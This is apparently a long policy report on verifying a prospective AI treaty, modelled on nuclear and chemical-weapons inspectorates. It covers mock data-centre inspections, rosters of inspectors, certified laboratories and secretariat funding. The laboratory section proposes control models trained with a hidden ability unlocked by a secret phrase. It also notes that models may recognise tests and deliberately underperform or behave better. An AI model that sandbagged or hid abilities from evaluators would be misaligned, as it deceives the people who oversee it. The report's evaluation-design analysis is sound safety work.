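The exercises do have a political benefit. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023, but Russian experts took part in Namibia. China has signed but not ratified the treaty, yet it gave technical support to a field test in a Slovak cave in 2025. *Pro et Contra* (2026), a paper from a CTBTO research fellowship, had urged all five nuclear-weapon states to take part in Namibia at a high level. Russian and Chinese involvement is an encouraging precedent for the joint American and Chinese tests that MIRI proposes for AI.

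### A mock inspection of a data centre

An AI exercise could be more realistic than the CTBTO's, because the host can carry out the forbidden act. A small training run is harmless, and the organizers can set a low cap for the exercise. If they rented 1,000 H100s and banned any run above 10^23 operations, the chips would pass that limit in about three days at 40% of peak speed.

Wasil and colleagues called for research on how an adversary might get around a verification system. An exercise could put that into practice as follows:

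1. The organizers draw lots to decide whether the host team will cheat in this round. Only the host and a small group of umpires know the result. The host should be innocent in at least half the rounds, or the inspectors will learn to report a violation every time.
2. The host declares its chips and its planned work. If it is cheating, it also carries out a forbidden training run and tries to hide it, for instance by faking the logs.
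3. The inspectors get a few days on site, with only the access a treaty would give them. The host may cover screens, object to questions and cause delays, as long as it stays within the rules.
4. The inspectors write down how likely they think a violation is, and what evidence they have, before the umpires reveal the answer.
5. Both teams explain what they did, and then they swap roles.

Wasil and colleagues thought inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden run at a declared data centre. The organizers could test this by letting the inspectors read such logs in only some rounds. They should also record how much the disguise slowed the training run, because a disguise that makes a run take five times as long has limited value to a cheat, even if it fools the inspectors every time.

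False alarms deserve as much attention as detection. The frontier estimate assumes 2,400 visits a year to large sites. Suppose five of those visits are to cheating sites, and inspectors catch 90% of cheats but wrongly accuse 5% of innocent hosts. They would raise about 120 false alarms a year and four or five true ones, and governments would soon ignore the alarms. If a second team with the same error rates checked every alarm independently, about six false alarms and four true ones would remain. In practice the two teams would make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

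To show with 95% confidence that their false-alarm rate is below 5%, inspectors would have to complete about 60 rounds with no violation without raising a false alarm. They could never do that many on site. The organizers could instead record power use, network traffic and logs from real and disguised runs, then give the recordings to analysts who do not know which is which. These desk rounds are cheap enough to repeat often. Site visits would test skills that recordings cannot, such as noticing a locked door or questioning a weak excuse.

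Companies will want to know what confidential information the inspectors take away. Before the exercise, the umpires could plant 20 invented secrets around the site, such as an unusual setting in the training code, a fake customer's name or the design of a non-existent chip. Afterwards, a separate team would try to recover the secrets by searching the inspectors' notes and devices and interviewing the inspectors. The umpires could also tell one inspector to act as a spy, to see whether the host or the other inspectors notice.

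The results for detection, false alarms and leaks should be reported separately, because negotiators have to weigh them against each other. If letting inspectors read the training code raised the detection rate from 60% to 90% and the number of leaked secrets from 2 to 12, the American and Chinese governments might reasonably disagree about whether the access was worth it, but they would have measurements to base their arguments on.

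Such an exercise would be fairly cheap. Renting 1,000 H100s for three weeks at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $1.3 million. Sixty participants at the Jordan exercise's cost per week would add $1.8 million, though an AI exercise would not need a desert camp. A yearly exercise would use less than 2% of a frontier inspectorate's budget. But a cluster of 1,000 chips is much easier to search than one of 100,000, so the organizers would also need to hold some rounds at a large commercial site with a willing owner.

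### The limits of inspector rosters

A roster costs much less than a standing staff of the same size and lets a secretariat expand quickly in a crisis. UNMOVIC used its roster this way. It sent 12 inspectors in its first group in November 2002, according to the IAEA's *Summary of the Press Briefing by the Spokesman for UNMOVIC*. By the end of February it had 202 people in Iraq.

Skills become outdated faster in AI than in seismology. Someone who last worked with a large cluster three years ago may not recognize current chips or know how engineers now split up a training run. Written tests like the CTBTO's would reveal some of these gaps. The secretariat should also bring in roster members for a few days each year to work on current hardware, and remove from the roster those who cannot keep up.

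Employers may refuse to release people, particularly at short notice. If a mission needs 60 inspectors and each roster member has a 50% chance of being free, a roster of 120 would fall short nearly half the time, while a roster of 150 would fall short less than 1% of the time. But this assumes that absences are unrelated. If 50 of the 150 worked for one company and it kept them all at home, the mission would almost always fall short. Many countries protect the jobs of military reservists, and an AI treaty could require the same protection for inspectors. The secretariat could also pay employers for the lost time and recruit mainly from universities, national AI institutes and electricity companies, which have less reason to obstruct an inspection.

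Conflicts of interest are harder to manage for a roster than for permanent staff. A permanent inspector can sell shares and stay away from a former employer's sites, but a roster member who works for an AI company goes back to it after seeing inside a competitor's data centre. Current employees of AI developers, chip designers and cloud companies should therefore not take part in real inspections. They could still join the host team in exercises, although they would then learn which tricks the inspectors miss. The secretariat could keep some of its methods out of those exercises.

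Teams also need practice working together. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, warned that investigations of biological weapons would suffer from delays, clumsiness and suspicions of bias if the UN had to assemble inspectors with uneven training and no experience as a team. It wanted a permanent commission instead. For AI, permanent staff could do the routine visits and lead every mission. Roster members could join the same leaders in exercises each year, so that they know each other before a real inspection.

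## Using certified outside laboratories for testing

Some experts could help a secretariat without joining its staff or its roster. The OPCW sends chemical samples to "designated laboratories", outside laboratories that have passed its examinations, and so has access to some of the world's best analytical chemists. An AI secretariat might ask national AI institutes and universities to test models in the same way.

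### How the OPCW handles a sample

US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the treaty's rules for samples, and OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, a poster from around 2014, describes how inspectors carry them out. The process goes like this:

1. The inspectors ask for a sample, and somebody from the inspected state or site takes it while they watch. The inspectors can take it themselves if the host has agreed beforehand. A soil sample usually weighs 250 grams.
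2. The team divides the sample into eight portions. One goes to the inspected state, which can use it to check the result. The inspectors analyse two on site and keep five in reserve.
3. The inspectors seal the reserve portions and record everyone who handles them from then on.
4. If the team leader recommends outside analysis, the Director-General selects at least two designated laboratories. The OPCW does not disclose which ones it uses, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.
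5. The portions get new code numbers and travel with two comparison samples, as Atas, the head of a Turkish designated laboratory, explains. The blank is the same kind of material without the suspect chemicals, and the control is the same material with known chemicals added. A laboratory that finds a nerve agent in the blank has probably contaminated its equipment, and one that finds nothing in the control is not sensitive enough.
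6. The laboratories work separately and return any leftover material. The secretariat compares their findings and puts them in the inspection report, with details of the equipment and methods.

If the first two laboratories disagreed, the reserve would normally be large enough for a third to try.

The OPCW still uses this system. The OPCW (2026) reported that its teams took 15 samples in Syria in November 2025 and January 2026 from three sites that the former government had never declared. A sample from one of these sites had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent in August 2025, and the team took four more there for designated laboratories to analyse.

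### How laboratories earn and lose their status

The OPCW gives laboratories proficiency tests, in which they must identify chemicals known only to the organizers. In the test that ran from October 2025 to March 2026, the samples contained seven such chemicals. A laboratory got an A for identifying all seven, a B for six, a C for four or five and a D for three or fewer. The OPCW (2026) awarded 14 A's, eight B's, three C's and two D's.

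Laboratories must name the right chemicals and prove each identification with data. A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals and still got a D because its data did not prove any of them. Laboratories that make mistakes must explain the cause and what they have done about it before they can enter the next test.

To qualify, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and at least two A's and a B on its last three tests. Even a laboratory with a 90% chance of identifying each chemical would earn those grades only about 36% of the time, while one with a 98% chance would earn them about 93% of the time.

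Designated laboratories must take a test at least once a year. Since 2016, OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) have also allowed good work on real samples to count as an A, provided the laboratory correctly identifies the chemicals in the controls.

After a poor result, the OPCW can suspend a laboratory or withdraw its status, and either way it stops sending the laboratory real samples. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024) gives the rules for laboratories that analyse samples such as blood and urine. One C or D grade, or two B's in a row, leads to suspension. The suspension ends when the laboratory's two latest grades are both A's or an A and a B. The rules treat false positives separately, probably because wrongly reporting a nerve agent could lead to a false accusation against a state.

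OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries. Four are suspended. Judging by the published grades, these are the Japanese, Polish and Romanian laboratories and one of India's two. China, Russia, South Korea and the United States also have two each. Brazil has the only one in Latin America, and Africa has none, though laboratories from Nigeria and South Africa each earned a B in the latest test.

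Most of the 29 laboratories belong to armed forces or defence research agencies, so the OPCW depends on institutions with a stake in the results. It reduces the risk of bias by having rivals check each other. For a 2026 biomedical test, the OPCW (2025) chose a British defence laboratory to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory to help evaluate the results.

### The nuclear networks and who pays

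The IAEA has its own laboratory near Vienna and a network of outside laboratories in member states. The outside laboratories do much of their work on environmental samples. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and the laboratories check the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium that could reveal undeclared nuclear activity.

The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 top priorities for outside support, two of which concern its whole laboratory network. One is better quality control, especially for particle analysis, including certified reference materials with known contents. The other is more capacity, which the Agency hopes to get by replacing important instruments on time, using existing laboratories more and qualifying new ones.

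Improvements like these depend heavily on voluntary contributions. This is a risky way to fund quality control, because a government that disputes a result will first ask for evidence that the laboratory was right.

The test-ban treaty names the CTBTO's radionuclide laboratories, which re-examine filters from the monitoring stations and check the stations' measurements. The treaty provides for the CTBTO to pay them a fee for each analysis. The OPCW's secretariat runs the proficiency tests for its laboratories, but the laboratories or their governments must pay for the buildings, instruments and staff needed to pass them.

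An AI secretariat would do better to pay laboratories for each test, as the CTBTO does, so that no government can delay a result by cutting its institute's budget. But it should admit them by examination, as the OPCW does, because a list fixed in a treaty would be hard to change when a new institute became better than an old one.

### Joint tests by national AI institutes

The closest thing to such a network in AI is a group of national institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As of November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) had found three joint exercises, the latest from July 2025.

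In the first joint testing exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. They examined its general knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text.

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and languages. For the language part, institutes tested the safeguards of two downloadable models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. People and a language model both graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language, as did the level of agreement between the human and AI graders, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

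The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. Participants from eight countries and the European Commission looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. They used both downloadable and closed models. Only three members ran the cybersecurity evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

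These exercises are good evidence that institutes can share tasks and work to a common plan, but much weaker evidence that the institutes would reach the same verdict on a model. The organizers mainly wanted to improve testing methods, and unlike proficiency tests, the exercises had no hidden right answer against which to grade each institute.

Participation is also a problem, because the United States did not take part in the third exercise and China did not take part in any. By contrast, American, Chinese, Russian and Iranian laboratories all earned A's in the OPCW's latest test.

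### A certified network for AI

For AI, a fixed copy of the model would replace the sealed sample. The secretariat would calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the copy, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters even one of the model's weights. The fingerprint should also cover the model's standing instructions, tools and settings, since changing any of these can affect the results. To check that customers get the same model, the secretariat could send identical prompts to the public service and the fixed copy, then compare the next-word probabilities from each.

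Testing uses up a soil sample but not a fixed copy, so a laboratory could repeat a disputed test on the copy as often as it liked, even years later.

The control would be a model with a planted ability. The secretariat could teach a downloadable model an invented skill, such as breaking into an operating system that does not exist, and then train it to hide the skill unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. An invented skill would do no harm if it leaked. The blank would be the original model. Laboratories would receive both models without knowing which was which.

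This control would also measure how thoroughly each laboratory tests. Suppose the model solves 80% of the tasks with the secret phrase. A laboratory that gets it to solve 60% of them without the phrase has brought out three quarters of its ability. A little retraining can often undo a planted lock, but an ability that a model picked up in ordinary training may be harder to bring out. A good grade would therefore show that the testers are competent, but they could still miss something in a real model.

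Grades could follow the OPCW's pattern, with credit only for abilities that the laboratory proves with complete records. But the tests would have to be more frequent than the OPCW's two a year. At that rate, a new laboratory needs at least a year to complete three, and by then an AI laboratory's methods could be out of date. A test every three months, with new planted skills each time, would be more suitable.

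### Where the analogy with chemistry fails

Two careful laboratories may get different results from the same AI model because one tried harder, whereas careful chemists testing the same soil should find the same nerve agent. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A laboratory that makes ten attempts has a 40% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and one that makes a hundred has a 99% chance. Better tools or a few days of extra training could widen the gap.

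The secretariat should set a minimum number of attempts and a minimum amount of engineering work for each test. If two laboratories test a model and only one gets it to do something dangerous, that result should normally count, because the other laboratory may not have tried hard enough. Before the secretariat accepts this result, the other laboratory should repeat the successful test from the records, in case the model had found a leaked answer or the task had a fault.

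Unlike a nerve agent, a model may notice that it is being tested and deliberately behave better or perform worse. Leading models often mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. Laboratories can make tests look like ordinary work, and with access to the weights they can look for signs that the model is holding back. A second laboratory adds little if it uses similar tests, since the model could recognize both sets. The two laboratories should write their tasks separately, even though this makes their scores harder to compare.

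Chemical companies also worry about trade secrets, and some let inspectors use their instruments only in a restricted mode, which limits how fully the chemists can identify what is in a sample. The risk is much greater for AI, because anyone who steals a copy of a model's weights has the whole product. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive, so sending copies to several laboratories would be reckless.

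Outside laboratories should test a model by connecting to a single copy on secure computers that the secretariat controls. They could then send tasks and see answers without being able to take the model's weights. A rival could still train its own model on the answers. More attempts make a test more reliable but also give a rival more answers to train on, so the secretariat would have to limit how many it releases.

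The OPCW can hide where a sample came from by giving it a new code number, but hiding who made a leading AI model is much harder because testers can often recognize it from its style. A national institute could be lenient with its own country's model or unfair to a rival's. It would also learn how to bring out the dangerous abilities it found, and its own government might want to use those abilities.

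The secretariat could give each model to one laboratory from a rival country and one from a country without a leading developer. An American model might go to a Chinese institute and a Singaporean one. Neither government could then easily hide a bad result, but the United States would have to let Chinese specialists test its best models.

### How much expertise could stay outside

Model testing is the work most obviously suited to outside laboratories. If 50 of the 150 or so scarce specialists in the frontier estimate were model evaluators, the secretariat might keep 15 to design the planted models, set the minimum effort and settle disagreements. The other 35 could stay at their institutes. Without any staff who could do the tests themselves, the secretariat could not tell a good report from a careless one.

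The cost looks manageable. A test with 1,000 tasks and 100 attempts at each, at $2 an attempt, would cost $200,000 in computing. Not counting the testers' pay, testing 50 models a year at two laboratories each would cost $20 million, or about 11% of the frontier inspectorate's budget.

Recordings of power use and network traffic, like those for the desk exercises, might suit outside laboratories even better than models do. Unlike some models, a recording cannot detect that it is being tested, and its theft would harm a company far less than the theft of its weights. Inspectors could make recordings at real sites, remove identifying details about the owner and send sealed copies to two laboratories. Each laboratory would judge whether the recording came from a training run. Recordings of models serving customers as usual could be the blanks, and recordings of known training runs could be the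 controls. The secretariat would still need its own people at the site to confirm that the recording was genuine.

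## Whether member states pay enough and on time

A secretariat needs money every year for inspectors, training courses and outside laboratories. Governments can leave it short by agreeing on a budget that is too small for the work, or by failing to pay their shares of a reasonable one. A small budget weakens an inspectorate slowly, while missed payments can stop its work within months. A cash reserve can help with missed payments, but it does little when the budget buys less every year.

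### Budgets that stand still while costs rise

Members of international bodies often argue about how fast the budget should grow instead of what the body needs. Zero real growth at least lets the budget keep up with inflation, but zero nominal growth fixes the cash amount, so the budget buys less as prices rise.

If costs rise by 3.8% a year, the same work costs 20.5% more after five years (1.038^5 = 1.205), and a frozen budget buys only 83% of what it used to (1 ÷ 1.205). An inspectorate that began with 300 inspectors could then afford about 250.

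The 3.8% is the IAEA's own estimate for 2026 and 2027. The Agency proposed raising its budget only in line with inflation in those years, as it had for 2025, but its members froze it instead. The IAEA puts the reduction from its proposal at €51.0 million, about €16.8 million in 2026 and €34.2 million in 2027. The second figure is larger because the 2027 budget lacks both years' increases.

Few governments defended the freeze when the IAEA's budget committee discussed the 2027 figures in May 2026. The G77 (2026), a group of developing countries, spoke jointly with China and described the freeze as another 3.8% cut. The EU (2026) warned that repeated freezes would eventually harm the Agency's programmes, but supported the budget "in the spirit of consensus". Seeking consensus seems to favour low budgets, because governments that want a larger budget give way to those that refuse to pay more.

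Other verification bodies have also had their budgets frozen. The CTBTO's members froze its budget for 2026 and 2027. The OPCW's budget was frozen for about a decade, and its head, Fernando Arias, said in 2021 that it could not maintain its programmes under a freeze. Its members then allowed a limited move towards zero real growth for 2022 and 2023, and approved the budget by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. A vote can therefore produce a larger budget than consensus would, although the governments that lose the vote may be less willing to pay.

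The IAEA's responsibilities have grown. It gained 20 members in ten years, and it now applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material and a record number of facilities. Yet the number of field verifications has hardly changed since about 2020. This could mean that the Agency has become more efficient, or that it can't afford more visits. The number of visits alone isn't enough to tell which, because it depends partly on the budget.

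An AI inspectorate could fall behind even without inflation because the computing capacity it has to check is growing so fast. The treaty could make the budget rise automatically with prices and the number of declared sites. The IAEA has had an agreed method for adjusting its budget for prices since 2018, but its members chose not to apply it. An automatic increase would be safer if the treaty required a two-thirds vote to cancel it.

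Tight budgets also lead organizations to postpone costs. The IAEA pays for its retired employees' health insurance out of each year's budget and has set nothing aside for future costs. At the end of 2023 it had a long-term liability of €409 million, almost a full year's budget. A new secretariat could avoid this by saving for such costs from the first year.

### What governments get for voluntary money

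The IAEA's 2026 budget lists €187.6 million of work and investment that the regular budget doesn't cover, equal to 42% of the regular budget. Nuclear security, which helps states protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage, depends on donors much more than safeguards do. It has €7.3 million from the regular budget and needs another €43.0 million from donors, or 85% of its total.

Donors have good reasons to give, because they can support work that other members won't fund and they don't have to wait for a general agreement. The EU and several of its members pay for COMPASS, a programme that helps countries build the skills and systems they need for safeguards. The programme probably makes inspections easier for everyone.

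The Agency ends up with many separate projects instead of one set of priorities. According to the EU (2026), the Agency's internal oversight office found that the frozen budget could fragment the Agency's work. APLN also warned that voluntary funding can weaken the Agency's neutral international character. The CTBTO is also relying more on voluntary support, which its head, Robert Floyd, described as "increasingly critical" in its latest annual report.

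To supplement government funding, the IAEA's programme for 2026 and 2027 includes a search for private finance and "non-traditional donors". The conflict of interest is small when a company pays for cancer treatment in a poor country, but serious when it pays for the cameras in its own plant, even if it asks for nothing in return.

AI companies could offer help, such as free computing power or the loan of engineers, that a secretariat short of money might find especially hard to refuse. The treaty should therefore ban gifts from any company that the secretariat inspects. It could also limit voluntary contributions to perhaps 10% of verification spending and put them all in a common fund, so that donors can't choose which countries get more attention. Some donors would give less under these rules, but the secretariat would mainly lose the contributions that gave donors the most influence.

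### Dues that arrive late or never

IAEA members must pay by 1 January or within 30 days of receiving the bill, whichever is later, but many pay months after that. The United States has long paid some international bodies towards the end of the calendar year, partly because its own financial year starts in October. A secretariat can plan for a payment that is nine months late only if it can rely on the money arriving then.

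Several organizations had serious shortfalls in 2025 and 2026. The IAEA figures below come from the EU (2026), and the rest come from CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026), Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), and AZERTAC's *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen*.

| Organization | Date | Unpaid contributions | Main late payers |
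|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Accounts for 2025 | €124.2 million | United States and China |
| CTBTO | August 2026 | 27 states had paid part of their 2026 dues and about 65 had paid nothing | United States (nothing paid); China and Russia (part paid) |
| OPCW | November 2026 | About €21 million, a quarter of the annual budget | United States |
| UN regular budget | December 2025 | Nearly $1.6 billion | United States |

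The United States and China together owe about 45% of the IAEA's budget each year, and both have increasingly paid late, according to APLN. The American share is about €110 million, so one missed American payment would nearly equal the Agency's €124.2 million shortfall.

The IAEA ran short of cash in 2023 but recovered in 2024 after members paid. By November 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, was reporting a "serious liquidity situation", according to the EU (2025). In June 2026 he told the Board of Governors that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid, the EU (2026) said. Grossi also warned that without significant payments the Agency could not meet its legal obligations. It was still operating in the autumn, so it must have found some money, but APLN still described a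 financial crisis in mid-September.

The UN went through a similar year on a larger scale. In October 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a "race to bankruptcy" and proposed a 2026 budget 15.1% below the previous year's (Global Issues, *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget*, 2025). In June 2026, Russia's foreign ministry said the United States owed $2 billion of a $2.6 billion shortfall (Izvestia, 2026). Russia has an interest in embarrassing Washington, but the figure is plausible because the United States owes the largest share of the UN budget.

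An accounting rule made the UN's problem worse. If members approved a budget of $100 million but paid only $80 million, the UN could spend only $80 million. It then had to credit the "unspent" $20 million against members' future bills, even though it had never received the money. The General Assembly ended this requirement on 30 June 2026, according to *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (Global Issues, 2026). The change prevents future losses but brings in no new cash. UN officials still feared that money would run out by the end of August, according to *UN risks going broke by August end* (Louis, 2026).

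The United States then paid $725 million in September, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026). That is slightly less than its share of one year's regular budget, and only about a third of its debt if the Russian figure is right. The payment still shows that a large debtor may resume paying after a long delay, so a secretariat with enough cash to operate until then might avoid permanent cuts.

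Reliable allies can also pay late. According to the FAO, by the end of August 2026 Britain had paid none of its FAO dues for the year, and Germany had paid the dollar portion but not the euro portion. Neither owed anything from earlier years. The United States owed about 1.35 years' worth of dues from 2025 and before, in addition to its 2026 dues.

A government that supports a secretariat's work may still not pay for it. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, noted that the State Department itself had said that two of the affected bodies directly advanced US national security. The United States could likewise limit funding for an AI treaty's secretariat even if American officials thought inspections of Chinese data centres were essential.

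### How missing money affects inspections

A secretariat can't quickly cut most of its costs, because they are salaries it owes its employees. The IAEA spends 74% of its operating budget on pay. If it lost a quarter of its income and kept all its staff, it would have almost nothing left for equipment, laboratories, offices or the travel its inspectors need to carry out inspections.

Something close to this is happening at the OPCW. Its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff in November 2026 that operational activities would pause in December while the organization took stock. Deutsch reported that the pause could interrupt the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. The timing is particularly bad because Syria's new government has been helping inspectors find weapons the former government hid. A month earlier, Koblentz (2026) had warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that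 the United States had halted funding for this kind of work.

The effects at the IAEA are harder to measure. Tight budgets have helped keep some of its professional posts vacant, but the CTBTO cut its vacancy rate to 5% in 2025 despite its own money problems. The IAEA spent 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025 despite the unpaid dues, presumably by using up cash. That would help explain why it came so close to running out the following summer. There is no clear public evidence that it cancelled inspections for lack of money.

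An AI inspectorate would have less room for delay, because a forbidden training run can finish within hours. The secretariat should therefore decide in advance which work continues when money runs short. Monitoring the largest clusters and answering alarms should come first, while training courses, conferences and visits to small clusters can wait.

### Why losing a vote seldom moves a large payer

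The IAEA's only penalty for unpaid dues is loss of the vote after two years' arrears. The UN has a similar rule for voting in the General Assembly. APLN judged that the IAEA's penalty has so far been enough to deter long defaults. But it does nothing about shorter ones. The United States could fall almost €220 million behind, half the Agency's annual budget, and keep its vote by paying just enough to stay below the limit.

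Small countries have more reason to worry about losing their votes. Iran lost its vote in the General Assembly over unpaid dues and regained it in January 2022, after South Korea used frozen Iranian funds to pay about $18 million. The vote was one of Iran's few forms of influence at the UN.

The United States has many sources of influence besides its General Assembly vote. It can offer intelligence, equipment and voluntary money, and its debts to the UN don't affect its veto in the Security Council. When it came close to losing its General Assembly vote in 1999, Congress agreed to pay $926 million of arrears on condition that the UN made reforms. The threat of losing the vote may have helped to bring in the money, but one of the reforms permanently reduced the maximum American share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%.

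UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, applied the penalty in full to the United States. American law required the country to stop paying in 2011, when UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member. The United States lost its vote in 2013 and left at the end of 2018, owing about $600 million. It returned in 2023, partly because American officials worried about China's influence there. That concern did more to bring in the money than the loss of the vote had.

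Some international bodies charge interest on late dues. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, says it charges 3% a year from the fourth month of the financial year and 6% from the seventh. If the IAEA did the same and the United States paid its €110 million bill at the end of the year, the interest would come to about €4 million. That is a reasonable charge for a late payer, but a government that refuses to pay its dues may refuse to pay the interest too.

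An AI treaty could impose a stronger penalty by withholding inspection results from any member whose dues are more than six months late. The United States and China would each join mainly to learn what the other was doing, so losing the results would matter to them. Withholding results would also be dangerous, because a government that couldn't see the evidence might assume its rival was cheating. To reduce that risk, the secretariat could withhold only routine reports and still warn every member of a suspected violation. It should also keep inspecting members that are behind on their dues, or a government could escape inspection by not paying.

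### The case for tight budgets

Governments can resist higher budgets without wanting to weaken inspections. They answer to taxpayers, and an organization whose budget grows every year has little reason to drop old projects. The IAEA found €4.4 million of savings for 2026 and 2027 and used them for other work. Even the EU, which worries about the effects of the freeze, wants the Agency to keep looking for savings, including by using AI in administration.

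The size of the cut is also open to argument. The IAEA's 3.8% adjustment adds 1.8 percentage points to forecast euro-area inflation of about 2%. If the Agency's costs rose by only 2% a year, five years of frozen budgets would reduce its purchasing power by 9% instead of 17%. Critics of the freeze should explain why the Agency's costs rise so much faster than prices generally. Even with 2% cost growth, though, the efficiencies would cover only roughly 17% of the smaller reduction, compared with about 9% of the €51.0 million reduction at 3.8%.

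A more important argument against letting the secretariat fund itself is that governments would have few peaceful ways to restrain it. Its inspectors would enter some of the world's most valuable facilities and see information that companies would pay a great deal for. A budget vote gives governments a regular opportunity to ask what the secretariat has done and whether it should do less.

This is a good reason to let members vote on the budget, but not to let one of them withhold its share after the vote, which overrides a decision it made with the others. Members can also supervise a secretariat in less damaging ways. The IAEA has an external auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, who gave its 2025 accounts a clean opinion. AI treaty members could add an independent review of the inspectorate every few years, with a right to cut programmes that failed it.

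### Keeping enough cash to continue

The simplest protection against late dues is a working capital fund, a reserve that an organization draws on until dues arrive and then refills. The IAEA has proposed increasing its fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. The EU supports this and expects discussions on the details in 2027.

One month's budget lasts longer than a month if most members still pay:

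months covered = 1 ÷ share of the budget that is missing

If the United States alone failed to pay its 25%, the fund would last four months. If China also failed to pay, the fund would last a little over two. To cover both for nine months, the IAEA would need about four months' budget, or four times the proposed fund. A frontier AI inspectorate costing $180 million a year would need about $60 million for the same protection. The IAEA's proposal would be an improvement, but it is too small for the delays the Agency faces.

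A shared fund also makes punctual members finance late ones. Instead, each state could deposit two years' dues in a neutral bank before it gains any rights under the treaty. The secretariat could draw on the deposit when that state was more than 90 days late, and the state would have to replace the money. An American deposit for a frontier inspectorate would be about $90 million at the IAEA's rates. The government would request this from Congress once, at a time when it wants the treaty to succeed. If the United States then stopped paying, the secretariat would have two years to find other money or reduce its work in an orderly way.

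National legislatures could also approve several years' dues at once. This would protect the secretariat from annual budget disputes unless a legislature later changed its mind. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved for public broadcasting over the next two years. Advance payment would be much safer than advance approval, because the secretariat would already have the money. It could offer a small discount to members that pay a year early.

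An endowment would give the secretariat a permanent income from investments. Supporting the whole frontier inspectorate would require $4.5 billion, assuming the secretariat could spend 4% of the endowment each year without reducing its real value. That is about 1% of the cost of the servers and networks in the 99 largest known AI data centres, but it is also 25 times the secretariat's annual budget, and governments that struggle to pay their annual dues are unlikely to contribute that much at once.

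A smaller endowment is more realistic. With $1.5 billion, the secretariat could spend $60 million a year on the chip register, secure networks and monitoring of the largest sites. Members would still vote on the other $120 million, so they would keep most of their control. Investing in a broad share fund would create a conflict of interest, because such a fund contains a lot of AI stock and would lose value if inspectors reported a serious violation. Government bonds avoid that conflict but usually earn less. The secretariat should hold them in several countries so that no single government can freeze the whole endowment.

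## International bodies funded by charges on industry

If companies paid an inspectorate directly, a dispute in a national legislature could not delay its funding. Several international bodies already get most of their income from an industry, and some collect it far more reliably than the IAEA collects dues from states. But most of them provide a service the industry wants, so they can secure payment more easily than an inspectorate could.

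### Oil companies pay by the tonne

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), based in London, pay people harmed by oil spills from tankers when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. The main fund, the 1992 Fund, has 123 member states. The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes it as "funded by oil industry, managed by governments".

Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year has to contribute. Member states report who received oil and how much. Their representatives then decide how much money the fund needs, and the rate follows from that:

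rate per tonne = total levy ÷ total oil received in all member states

A levy of £8 million for administration and smaller claims was set in November 2025 (IOPC Funds, 2025). Spread over 1,445 million tonnes of oil, this was 0.55 pence a tonne, so a refinery that received 10 million tonnes owed about £55,000. Levies for three large incidents added about 1.8 pence a tonne and brought the total to £34.5 million. At $70 a barrel, the combined charge is less than 0.01% of the price of the oil.

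Since the rate depends on the budget, a fall in trade does not reduce the fund's income. The oil subject to the levy fell by 7% between 2017 and 2023, which meant a higher rate per tonne. The total levy varies a lot because it depends on claims. Companies paid no general levy for 1999, 2005, 2009 or 2020, but the *Prestige* spill off Spain in 2002 led to a £75 million levy due in March 2004.

The fund invoices companies directly, and nearly all of them pay. By October 2025, £3.1 million (0.42%) of the £745.1 million it had levied since it began remained unpaid, according to the IOPC Funds' *Rapport sur les contributions* (2025). One company in Iran and one in Venezuela owed about three quarters of the unpaid amount. The Iranian company tried to pay in 2023, but banking sanctions blocked the transfer. Payment rates were also high in the past, with more than 99% of the levies for 2000 paid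 by the following October (IOPC Funds, 2001). By comparison, the IAEA's unpaid contributions in its 2025 accounts equalled more than a quarter of its annual budget.

The 0.42% figure makes collection look better than it is, because unreported oil is not invoiced. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had reports outstanding, and the Dominican Republic's went back 26 years. In September 2023, the reports received covered 95% of the expected oil, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*. Missing reports therefore kept about 5% of the expected oil from being invoiced, at least for a time, when only 0.25% of all past levies were unpaid.

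Since late 2023 the fund's Director has been able to send invoices based on estimates. The first invoices went to six states in March 2025. Panama then submitted its missing reports, but by October the other five had paid nothing towards bills of about £770,000.

Inaccurate reports can be a bigger problem than missing ones. In 2017 the fund wrote off £826,000 that two Russian companies owed, because the oil reports contained errors that nobody had corrected in time. The treaty makes a state cover losses that result from its failure to report. Russia argued that this rule did not apply because it had submitted reports, even if they were inaccurate.

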